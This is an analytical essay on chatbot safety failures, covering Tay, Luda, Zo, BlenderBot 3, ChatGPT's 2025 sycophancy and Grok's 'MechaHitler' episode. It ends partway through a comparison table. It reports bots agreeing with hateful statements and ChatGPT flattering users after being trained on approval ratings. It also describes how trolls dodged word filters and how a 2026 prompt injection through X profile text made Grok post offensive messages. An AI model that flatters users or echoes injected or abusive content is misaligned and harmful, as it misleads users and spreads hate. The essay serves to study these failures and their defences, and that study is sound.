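This is right about most of Tay's tweets but too generous to the people who dictated some of them. A man who types a racist sentence and tells a bot to post it has chosen every word. He is responsible for the post, much as if he had paid someone to put up a poster, and Microsoft is responsible for giving him the means to publish it. Blaming him doesn't reduce the company's responsibility, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them.

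Some philosophers doubt that anyone can be fully responsible once software learns for itself. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues discuss Matthias's 2004 argument that the operators of a learning machine can't be responsible for behavior they can't predict, which leaves a "responsibility gap". Miller and colleagues have a good reply, which is that the operators still choose whether to release the machine, to how many people and under what supervision. The gap would be a problem if a company had taken every reasonable precaution and something terrible happened anyway. Microsoft hadn't done so with Tay, because it left in place a command that made the bot post whatever anybody typed.

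Users deserve less of the blame when they didn't choose the words. The person who asked Tay about Ricky Gervais did nothing wrong, and the one who asked whether it supported genocide was at most setting a trap that the bot should have avoided. In Luda's case, the men who wrote the harassment guides are to blame for the guides and how they used them. But Scatter Lab chose the messages Luda drew its answers from, so the company is responsible for Luda's remark about lesbians, even if the user hoped for something offensive.

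## What filters catch and what they miss

Tay and Luda both had several defenses, although many people assumed after Tay's failure that Microsoft had released it without any filters. According to *Let’s Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O’Hara and Taylor, 2018), developers of other Twitter bots could hardly believe that the company had apparently not used even a list of banned words. As far as outsiders can tell, most of the two bots' defenses looked for particular words or subjects, and people can be abusive without using a banned word or raising a banned subject.

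### The filters on Tay and Luda

Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had "some filters for vulgarity and the like". The article doesn't specify whether these checked users' messages, Tay's replies or both. Microsoft had also filtered the public data used to build Tay and prepared answers for some sensitive political subjects. According to New America, for example, Tay gave a prepared reply if a user brought up Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold.

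A canned answer covers only a subject that somebody at the company has thought of. Tay told a user that the Holocaust was made up, so either Microsoft hadn't prepared an answer on that subject or the software didn't use it. Tay's nearly identical replies condemning Gamergate may also have been canned, written by Microsoft either before the launch or later that day. Whatever made Tay decline to comment on antisemitic remarks evidently didn't apply to the "repeat after me" game, in which Tay posted one on command. A filter that checked every reply just before posting might have caught that remark.

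Luda rejected certain keywords from the start, and Scatter Lab had added a list of banned words for its replies after a pilot with about 2,000 people. A pilot of that size will find common problems but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose that one user in 10,000 would think of a particular way to provoke the bot. The chance that at least one of the testers tries it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{2000} \approx 0.18$$

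so the company would probably not hear of it before the launch. Among Luda's 750,000 users, about 75 people would try it, and one of them could post the method on a forum for everyone else.

### Why word lists fail

Schlesinger and colleagues describe *wordfilter*, a free word list for Twitter bots. A bot that uses it throws away any draft tweet that contains an entry, even inside a longer word. One entry is a slur for Pakistanis that is also the first four letters of "Pakistan", so the bot can never name the country. Another, meant to catch insults to gay people, also blocks "homogenous". The list's creator, Kazemi, accepted this because he would rather lose a few harmless words than let a slur through.

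Matching only whole words would allow "Pakistan" but miss plurals and misspellings of the slur it contains. Neither whole-word nor substring matching can take into account who is speaking. Schlesinger and colleagues quote the writer Gloria Naylor, who recalled how the Black people in her grandmother's living room used the n-word among themselves and gave it their own meaning.

Microsoft used word lists on a large scale with Zo, the English-language bot launched in late 2016 to succeed Tay. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) studied the complete chats of 2,000 Zo users and described how the bot's engineers defended it. Zo was a retrieval chatbot built on XiaoIce's technology, with more than 80 million pairs of messages and replies from public forums. Its list of trigger words and phrases soon passed 100,000 entries.

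Users worked out what triggered the filters and avoided it, for instance by replacing letters with digits or swapping banned words for innocent ones. Words such as "sausage", "bang", "shoot" and "weed" posed a different problem because people use them both innocently and offensively, so Zo's developers had to add software that took the surrounding words into account. The developers also joined troll communities such as 4chan to learn new tricks in advance. In one post there, a user warned the others that Zo now checked messages backwards as well as forwards.

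Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, measured how much a word list misses. They took 500 lines from a collection of conversations in which paid workers had tried to goad chatbots into offensive replies, and ran three tools on them. The first was a list of offensive words. The second was Perspective, a widely used program that scores text for toxicity, and the third was a classifier trained on examples of unsafe dialogue. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

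| Tool | Unsafe lines caught, out of 217 | Harmless lines flagged, out of 283 |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15 | 1 |
| Perspective | 75 | 16 |
| Dialogue classifier | 107 | 45 |

Nearly every line the word list flagged was unsafe, but it missed 93 percent of the unsafe lines. The classifier caught about half of them and wrongly flagged one harmless line in six. In another test, it flagged a bot for saying it preferred whiskey to wine. All three tools would probably do better on everyday swearing, since the workers were being offensive on purpose and often subtly, but the people on /pol/ were also being offensive on purpose.

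### Abuse without abusive words

Dinan and colleagues distinguish three ways a chatbot's replies can do harm. The bot can start the abuse itself, which they call the *instigator effect* and name after Tay. It can go along with a user's abuse, which they call the *yea-sayer effect* and name after ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly reflected people's statements back to them. It can also give bad advice when someone's safety depends on the answer, which they call the *impostor effect*.

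A filter on the bot's replies has the best chance against the instigator, because the offensive content is in the reply. Even then, whether a reply is acceptable may depend on who hears it. Dinan and colleagues mention a bot that read out a news item saying that Santa Claus was definitely dead, which is a problem only if a child is listening.

The yea-sayer is much harder to catch. Suppose a user types "People from Eastmere shouldn't be allowed to have children" and the bot answers "Yes, I agree". As with "Ha, so true" earlier, the reply contains no word that anyone would ban, but this time neither does the user's message. To recognize the abuse, the filter has to assess the message and reply together and interpret, at least roughly, what the message means.

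Although the instigator effect is named after Tay, some of Tay's best-known replies were examples of the yea-sayer effect. When a user asked whether it supported genocide, it answered "I do indeed". Brinkman and Grudin write that Tay engaged people by repeating and elaborating on their statements, in the tradition of ELIZA. A bot that does this will often agree with whatever users say. Luda replied "I personally think so" to the suggestion that women's rights were unimportant. Zo also tended to agree. In one test that Dinan and colleagues cite, a user claimed that women exaggerate their problems at work, and Zo answered "Heck women" with a sad face.

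Automatically detecting when a chatbot agrees with an insult was difficult. Dinan and colleagues gave several chatbots 510 insulting statements about social groups and tried three ways to detect agreement. One method counted a reply as agreement if it contained no negation, such as "not" or "don't". More than half of the replies from the chat model DialoGPT began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree with the insult, but this method counted them as disagreement because of the "don't". A classifier given both the insult and the reply did better, and flagged 72 percent of DialoGPT's replies as offensive.

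The bots also changed their answers when the researchers changed the wording slightly. One bot agreed strongly with a statement of the form "X are Y" but mildly disagreed after a small change such as adding "I think". So a company that tests one version of an insult and gets a good answer has learned little about how the bot will answer other versions.

As an example of the impostor effect, Dinan and colleagues cite a study in which a man told Apple's assistant Siri that he was taking OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks he could have that night. Siri responded by setting an alarm for 10 p.m., a reply that no list of offensive words would have stopped. The man concluded that he could drink until then, and the study's researchers rated the possible harm as death.

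The same reply can fail in more than one of these ways. If a lonely user writes that everyone would be better off without them, "Yes, I agree" is both a yea-sayer's answer and terrible advice. Bots like Luda are likely to receive such messages because their makers offer them as friends to lonely people.

### What a 99 percent filter lets through

Even a very accurate filter lets some abuse through when a bot talks a lot. Suppose that a bot writes 96,000 replies in a day, about as many as Tay posted, and that 5 percent of them are abusive before filtering. The filter catches 99 percent of the abusive replies and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest. These rates are invented, and the filter is far better than any of the three tools in the table. Then

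$$\text{missed} = 96{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 48$$

$$\text{wrongly blocked} = 96{,}000 \times 0.95 \times 0.02 = 1{,}824$$

The filter stops 4,752 abusive replies, which is a great improvement. But the 48 it misses would come to three an hour over Tay's sixteen hours, and a few screenshots are enough to cause a scandal. With a word list that caught only 15 in 217, as in the test by Dinan and colleagues, the bot would post about 4,468 abusive replies. Over the 70 million chats reported for Luda, even the 99 percent filter would miss 35,000 abusive replies, counting each chat as one reply.

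The company can make the filter stricter, but then it also blocks more harmless replies. If catching 99.9 percent of the abuse meant wrongly blocking 10 percent of everything else, the filter would miss about 5 abusive replies and block 9,120 harmless ones. Users would notice that the bot refused to answer one ordinary remark in ten.

The balance also depends on how common abuse is. If only 0.5 percent of the replies are abusive, the original filter stops 475 of them and blocks 1,910 harmless ones, so four out of five blocks are mistakes. An employee reading through the blocked replies could reasonably decide that the filter is too strict and loosen it shortly before trolls arrive and abuse increases.

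The calculation assumes misses are random, which is too optimistic when users are trying to beat the filter. A filter that passes a sentence once will normally pass it every time, so a user who finds one of the 48 can get the bot to produce it again and can tell other people how. The 99 percent was measured on an earlier collection of replies, and trolls will look for whatever that collection lacked.

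### Subjects Zo refused to discuss

Canned answers offer some protection against the yea-sayer effect, since a bot that refuses to discuss a group of people can't agree with an insult to them. Zo had a set of programs that looked for problematic messages and answered with a line meant to change the subject. If a user kept triggering them, the bot stopped replying for a while. Staff also removed replies about politics, sex, drugs, violence and religion from its response database.

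Despite its defenses, Zo told a reporter in 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, that the Quran was "very violent". A year later, Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin wrote in Quartz that Zo refused to engage with any mention of the Quran, the Torah or the Middle East, however innocent, though it would talk about Christianity. Microsoft may have tightened the rules after the first incident, in which case the change also kept Muslims from discussing their religion with Zo.

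An average rate of wrongly blocked replies can hide this sort of harm. In the example above, the filter wrongly blocked 2 percent of harmless replies. If 200 of the harmless replies mentioned Pakistan and the filter blocked that word, it would block all 200. Most users would never notice, but someone who wanted to talk about visiting a grandmother in Lahore would find that the bot changed the subject whenever Pakistan came up. Schlesinger and colleagues object to word lists mainly because blocking a country's name makes the country and its diaspora invisible.

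People may also want to discuss the blocked subject for reasons the company hasn't considered. Brinkman and Grudin mention Replika, a companion bot that many people used for sexual roleplay. When the company blocked explicit conversations in 2023, users complained that the change had harmed their mental health. The company may still have been right to block them, since it hadn't enforced any age limit.

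Microsoft kept Zo running for more than two years and over a million people talked to it, so its defenses worked much better than Tay's. The engineers who monitored conversations almost as they happened probably deserve some of the credit. Zo also benefited, as XiaoIce did, from talking to people mostly in private.

Schlesinger and colleagues wanted chatbots that could talk about race well instead of avoiding it. They proposed collecting conversations that discuss race in many different ways, including some in which a person challenges a racist remark, and training bots on them. This would take a lot of work, and they didn't test it. But it aims to teach a bot how to talk about race, which a list of forbidden words cannot do.

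### Cleaning the data or teaching a reply

If a bot picks up abuse from its training data, the natural remedy is to remove the abuse before training. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook compared this with several other methods. They started with BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that composed its own replies and had learned to chat from 1.5 billion Reddit examples.

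Researchers cleaned a chatbot's training data in two ways. The first removed any example in which a classifier judged the message or the reply unsafe. The second removed everything an author had written if more than 12 percent of that author's posts set off the classifier. The second method can catch remarks the classifier misses, because someone who is often openly abusive probably also writes subtler abuse, but it also removes that person's harmless posts.

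A model trained on data with the abuse removed doesn't learn how to respond to abuse. Xu and colleagues observed that their models often copied the user's message, so such a model might repeat an insult. Dinan and colleagues cite estimates that 5 to 30 percent of what people write to chatbots is abusive.

Xu and colleagues therefore tried what they called *baked-in* safety. They kept the abusive messages in the training data but changed the replies. In one of their examples, one person calls another ugly, and the original reply is "So are you!" Cleaning the data would delete the whole exchange, whereas the baked-in method keeps the insult and replaces the reply with an offer to talk about paddleboarding. The model learns to respond to abuse by changing the subject, and no longer needs a separate filter while people are using it.

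The researchers had to control how often the model saw these altered examples. In a very abusive dataset, the altered examples could outnumber the ordinary ones, and the bot might then respond to harmless questions, such as one about a pet cat, by suggesting paddleboarding.

They also kept the older method of checking the user's message and the bot's reply with a classifier, and sending a canned reply if either seemed unsafe. To improve the classifier, they paid people to provoke chatbots and mark each reply as safe or unsafe. This produced 5,784 conversations, from which Dinan and colleagues later took their 500 lines. About 40 percent of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

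Xu and colleagues found that the baked-in model was safer than other existing models and about as engaging. Dinan, who worked on both papers, later wrote that combining a classifier with a canned reply had worked best. These results show why deleting the abuse isn't enough, but they are six years old and come from models that were quick to copy and agree, so they don't show how well either method can work today. With both of the more successful methods, the bot also avoids the subject instead of discussing it, as Zo did.

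### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether developers should deliberately add toxic text to training data. They took theirs from a collection of posts on /pol/, the 4chan board whose users had targeted Tay.

The researchers trained language models with about a billion parameters each, using the Olmo-1B design. Every model got the same amount of clean web text, plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of its training data. The total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture to reduce the effect of chance.

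They expected toxic text to help because of how models represent concepts. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction among them. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of concept *i* as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If toxicity overlaps with, say, frank talk about illness, pushing the model away from toxicity also makes it worse at talking about illness. In a tiny test model, a rare concept became less entangled when the researchers added more examples of it.

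To reduce toxicity in the larger models, they used *inference-time intervention*, which finds a direction in parts of the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity, then shifts the activations away from it as the model writes. They gave each model 3,000 prompts from each of two standard sets, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and used Perspective to score the responses for toxicity from 0 to 100. They also measured each model's loss on ordinary text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

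| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen score | Real Toxicity Prompts score | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but with steering it could be much less toxic for a similar loss of quality. The best results came from training data that was ten percent 4chan. With more 4chan data, the steered models became more toxic, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model.

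The advantage is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. In the last two rows, where the loss is nearly the same, the 4chan model is far better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts. The benefit also depends on how the developer corrects the model. Adding 10 percent 4chan data lowered the ToxiGen score from 38.86 to 27.45 when Li and colleagues trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers instead of steering them, but only from 39.27 to 37.62 when they trained the models on good answers alone.

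They also tested automated attacks, which search for prompts that elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, 46 percent of 200 attacks succeeded against the clean model and 38.5 percent against the 4chan model. The difference of 15 attacks could easily be chance.

The study's reliance on Perspective is a weakness, since Perspective missed about two thirds of the unsafe lines in the test by Dinan and colleagues. Steering may have removed only the kinds of toxicity that Perspective recognizes. The 4chan models were also trained on more text in total. Adding the same amount of polite forum conversation to the clean model would have shown how much of the benefit came from the abuse itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models and data were small, and advise developers to find the right proportion for themselves.

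The result doesn't apply to a retrieval chatbot's response database, because the chatbot can send any insult stored there as a reply. Scatter Lab could have kept some labeled hateful messages in its training data and deleted every one it could find from the sentences Luda used as replies.

### Luda's return without stored replies

After Luda returned in October 2022 with a model that composed its own sentences, Scatter Lab could no longer correct it by deleting a bad reply. The new bot can produce sentences nobody has written before, so a filter has to check each reply as the bot generates it.

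In January 2021, Kim Jong-youn planned to train Luda on hostile messages marked as unacceptable. This was closer to baked-in safety than to cleaning the training data. The method suits a bot whose users are bound to insult it, as long as the bot learns answers that do more than agree or change the subject.

A fair test of the relaunch would compare how the old and new bots answered the same messages. Dinan and colleagues used four kinds in their tests: polite chat, ordinary tweets, abusive messages, and conversations in which someone was trying to provoke the bot. A test of Luda would also need questions about lesbians, disabled people and the other groups its first version insulted, each worded in several ways. Because the old database is gone, the old bot's answers would have to come from saved conversations.

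## Learning from users' ratings and from their live posts

BlenderBot 3, ChatGPT and Grok all embarrassed their makers, but only ChatGPT seems to have learned its fault from its users. None of the three stored users' sentences and sent them to strangers, so they fit less easily the lesson usually drawn from Tay, that a bot picks up whatever its users say. Meta, the owner of Facebook, wanted to improve BlenderBot 3 by training it on conversations with the public. OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT to win better ratings from users. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, read people's posts on X (formerly Twitter) before replying to them.

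### BlenderBot 3's first week

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for American adults in August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explained that paying people to talk to a bot doesn't produce enough data, and that paid workers may not discuss what ordinary users care about. The largest version of the bot had 175 billion parameters, could search the web, and stored notes on what a user had told it.

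Meta's researchers cited Tay as an example of the risk. They used a classifier and a list of keywords to check both the user's message and the bot's reply, and the bot changed the subject if either seemed unsafe. It still made antisemitic remarks within days, Meyer (2022) reported in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'*.

Users hadn't taught BlenderBot 3 to make antisemitic remarks. Shuster and colleagues noted that Meta would train the model in large batches and did not update it as people chatted with it, so what a user typed in the first week could affect only that user's own conversation. The remarks probably came from the model's training text (which included Reddit discussions), from web pages the bot found, or from users who steered the conversation toward them.

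Meta (2022) defended the release by noting that users had flagged only 0.11 percent of 260,000 replies as inappropriate. That is still about 286 replies, more than enough to attract press coverage. The percentage is also probably too low, because most people don't rate replies. In the data Meta had collected by mid-November, users had flagged about 0.1 percent of the bot's replies as inappropriate, while paid checkers who read a sample judged 1.1 percent to be inappropriate.

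### Telling helpers from trolls

Before training on these conversations, Meta needed a way to decide which users to trust. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested several methods on a simpler problem. They trained a classifier to recognize unsafe remarks, using examples labeled "safe" or "unsafe" by users, some of whom were lying.

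Paid workers wrote the sentences, but the users were simulated. Each training set had 200 sentences from about twenty users, who supplied about ten each, and half of the users were trolls. An ordinary troll gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time. The researchers then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labeled sentences, giving safe and unsafe ones equal weight so that guessing would produce an error rate of 50 percent.

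Their best method splits the examples into several parts, sets one aside, trains a model on the others, and uses that model to predict the labels of the part set aside. It repeats this for every part, so each example gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, the method throws out everything from that user. For the remaining users, it throws out only the labels that disagree. It then trains the final classifier on what is left.

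A gentler version gives each example a score that combines the label itself with the user's record. Let *y* be the user's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and *p* the predicted probability that the sentence is unsafe. Trust in a single label is

$$f = yp + (1-y)(1-p)$$

and the score is

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{f}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average trust in the same user's other labels and α sets how much the single label counts.

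For example, the model might give an uncertain prediction of *p* = 0.4 for the remark "People from Eastmere would be happier somewhere else", about the invented town from earlier. If a user labels it safe, *f* = 0.6. If that user's other labels average 0.2 and α is 0.5, the score is 0.4. If another user with an average of 0.9 also labels it safe, the score is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the method drops the first user's label and keeps the second's.

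The error rates for the main methods were as follows:

| Method | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | "Gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

With ordinary trolls, the combined method achieved most of the reduction from 31 percent to 8 percent that perfect knowledge would allow, and it did little harm when there were no trolls. Dropping whole users on its own worked less well because even trolls labeled some sentences correctly.

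The results in the last column, for gaslight trolls, are more worrying. These trolls submit only subtle abuse and always label it safe. None of the methods beat ordinary training against them, and most made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because there are no correctly labeled examples of such abuse. The model used to detect the trolls has probably learned from their labels that subtle abuse is safe.

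Ordinary chat looks a lot like the gaslight case. People who insult a group don't mark the insult as unacceptable, so a bot that imitates its users will treat it as an acceptable thing to say. The researchers also tried their approach on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot conversations. Considering a user's other messages did help find the trolls, but this test used a classifier that had already learned about abuse from reliable data. A company can probably filter its users only if it learns what counts as abuse from a source other than those users.

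### What the conversations taught BlenderBot

Meta trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on the public's conversations. Xu, Ju and colleagues analyzed about 228,000 of them in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, and about a quarter of the conversations met that definition.

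Paid checkers judged 83 percent of the bot's messages good, compared with 66 percent of the users' messages. They found 10 percent of the users' messages inappropriate, and 23 percent of those in adversarial conversations.

A bot that imitated these users would therefore have got worse, and Xu and colleagues confirmed this with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of the bot. They scored its replies with a reward model, which predicts whether people will approve of a reply. Adding the users' own messages to the training data lowered the share of good replies from 82.9 to 79.0 percent. Training on the bot's replies and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead raised it to 85.1 percent. The share rose to 90.4 percent when a reward model that had also learned from paid checkers rated all the replies used for training. That last figure is inflated because the same reward model guided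 the training and graded the result.

People also preferred the full-sized BlenderBot 3x. Paid checkers judged 94.4 percent of its replies good, up from 85.3 percent for the original, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3 to 0.4 percent. But these replies came from 213 conversations the researchers had already judged safe, so the comparison doesn't show how the bot would handle trolls.

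Filtering out unreliable users only raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on about 94,000 user ratings from 80.7 to 82.0 percent. A model trained on about 23,000 judgments by paid checkers reached 88.8 percent. The test favored the checkers somewhat because its labels came from paid annotators, but the gap is large. Paid workers' judgments were still the most useful data for training the reward model, although Meta had released the bot partly to avoid depending on them.

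Training for approval also failed to make the bot safer. In the most abusive conversations, 64.2 percent of the small model's replies were safe before this training and 59.8 percent afterwards. The drop may be partly due to chance, but the reward model was supposed to measure safety, among other things. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward gave safety too little weight and that some replies marked as good were unsafe.

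They then returned to the baked-in method, which keeps abusive messages in the training data but teaches the bot to answer them with a safe reply. Using the same canned line every time made almost all replies safe, but the bot used it so often that the share of good replies fell to 39.7 percent. Varying the line and also training the bot not to use it in harmless conversations worked much better. In the most abusive conversations, 99.6 percent of replies were then safe, and the share of good replies was back up to 90.4 percent. Here too, the same classifier chose the training examples and graded the result, so real users would probably have found more failures.

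Publicity also affected the conversations Meta collected. The researchers saw much less abuse when they tested the bot with a small advertising campaign before the launch. After the news stories and social media posts, people wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and its chief executive. When a company learns from its users after a scandal, some of those users may have come because of it.

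### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice is usually called *sycophancy*.

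OpenAI trains its models to score well on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*, the total is

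$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\times\text{quality} + w\times\text{approval}$$

The candid reply scores higher at *w* = 0.2, by 0.74 to 0.66, but the flattering reply scores higher at *w* = 0.4, by 0.72 to 0.68. The two are equal at *w* = 1/3. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI combines more than two signals, but they show how adding a signal that looks sensible can change the kind of reply a company gets, even if every user rates honestly.

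OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29 and blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, three days later, added that the update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

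The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI didn't claim that they were the only cause, and it described its findings as an early assessment. It could have settled the question by training the same update with and without the new signal and comparing the two models, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the launch. The new model did well on the company's standard tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general helpfulness. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it.

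The company also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judged their reaction partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval will do well when tested this way, so the trial was nearly useless for detecting flattery, though it could still have caught other faults.

The best warning came from staff who talked to the model and thought it felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched it anyway because its metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

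The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavior problems block a launch, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The last is the hardest, because users can rate a response immediately but may take months to discover that a business plan the chatbot praised was bad.

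### Why a troll filter wouldn't have helped

Tay's worst posts shocked most of the people who saw them. ChatGPT's fault was flattery, which pleases the person who receives it, so the people best placed to report it were the least likely to notice it. Tay's users could also make it post a particular sentence, whereas the people who rated ChatGPT's replies mostly didn't know what they were teaching it. Their ratings could change how ChatGPT behaved without any user's words passing from one conversation to another.

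This wasn't data poisoning either, since poisoning is deliberate. Ju and colleagues' method looks for users whose labels disagree with what a model learned from everyone else. If most people like flattery, their ratings will agree and the method will keep them. It might even remove the few users who gave flattery a thumbs-down, because they would look unreliable.

Other recent work on learning from real users faces the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* depends on balancing approval correctly against other goals. The guidelines in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* separate corrections from personal preferences, which would help if a user wrote "my plan has a mistake you didn't mention". But a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the reply was right or just pleasant.

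### Grok's sixteen hours

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized that Friday and explained that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had added some outdated instructions to those Grok followed when it replied to people on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation at length.

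xAI found the cause by removing instructions and seeing how Grok's behavior changed. It blamed three of them. The first told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The second told it to understand the tone and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

These instructions lead a bot to write antisemitic posts in a thread already full of them, though they would be reasonable for a bot that discusses football. xAI said they had made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in the thread, including hate speech, and put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values".

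The update was live for sixteen hours, about as long as Tay's first run on Twitter. xAI's staff noticed the offensive replies on the morning of July 8, but by the company's timeline the update stayed live until about 3 p.m. xAI could have switched the bot off much sooner, as Microsoft could have with Tay.

The three outdated lines that xAI blamed may not have been the whole cause. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reported that xAI had changed its published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. That instruction isn't among the three lines, but NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to it and reported that xAI had removed it on July 8. Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which is hard to explain if Grok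 was only echoing the people it was answering.

On the other hand, the revised instructions still allowed politically incorrect claims if they had good evidence, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If that line alone had caused the trouble, restoring a version of it should have brought the trouble back. This only weakly supports xAI's account, because the company had meanwhile told Grok to avoid engaging with people trying to provoke it. In a statement carried by CBS News, xAI also said it had begun to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

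Grok could produce Nazi propaganda, which neither its old instructions nor its new ones contained, because it had already learned from a huge amount of text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he wasn't surprised, since such models first train on unfiltered material from the internet. The instructions and the thread made Grok much more likely to use what it had learned.

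### Is reading a post a kind of learning?

Grok's failure came from how it responded to the text in its context. xAI blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model, which by its account would have been the same on July 7 and July 8. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs people about AI, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change a model's behavior quickly without a full update.

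Researchers do use the term "in-context learning" when a model picks up a pattern from the text in its prompt. But the posts in an antisemitic thread should not affect Grok's replies in a separate thread about gardening. If xAI had trained Grok on those posts, they could have affected its replies there too.

The distinction is less clear when a bot both posts in public and searches the web. A few days later, xAI discovered that its new model, Grok 4, searched the internet when asked for its surname, and sometimes found the "MechaHitler" meme and answered with it. Willison (2025) quoted the company's explanation and its fix, which was to instruct Grok not to rely on outside sources about its identity.

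Grok wrote something offensive, people spread it, and a later version read about it online and repeated it. No training had connected the two events. xAI couldn't delete the online record because other people had posted most of it. For the person who asked the question, the result was much the same as if the bot had learned it in training.

A company can change a prompt much faster than it can retrain a model, so it can introduce problems as quickly as it fixes them. The Decoder reported on a New York Times test of how successive prompts changed Grok's political answers. By July 11, the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination. A prompt can therefore quickly change many of a model's answers without completely overriding its training.

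### Similar incidents in 2026

In March 2026, Reuters' *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) relayed a Sky News report that X was looking into hateful posts Grok had written in response to users' prompts. Reuters couldn't verify the accompanying video, and it is unclear from the report whether users had dictated the words or only steered the bot toward them. Either way, the account suggests that the posts resulted from prompting rather than new training.

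A case in August 2026 is closer to Tay's "repeat after me". IBTimes UK (2026) reported that users had exploited a loophole involving the profile text on X accounts to make Grok post offensive messages. This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. It is harder for readers to spot than the trick used on Tay because the command doesn't appear in the conversation.

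Grok's other scandal of the year also began with users' commands, but it involved pictures. The Los Angeles Times article *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* (2026) described how people told Grok to alter photographs of real women and, in some cases, minors, and how it posted the results publicly. The fault was that Grok carried out requests xAI's own rules prohibited, which it could do without learning anything from users.

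### Five systems compared

The table uses the most likely route where the evidence is incomplete.

| System | Route | Source of the speech | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Repetition on command; probably retrieval; online learning unproven | Users who dictated posts; probably older public text | Hateful public posts | Microsoft took it offline |
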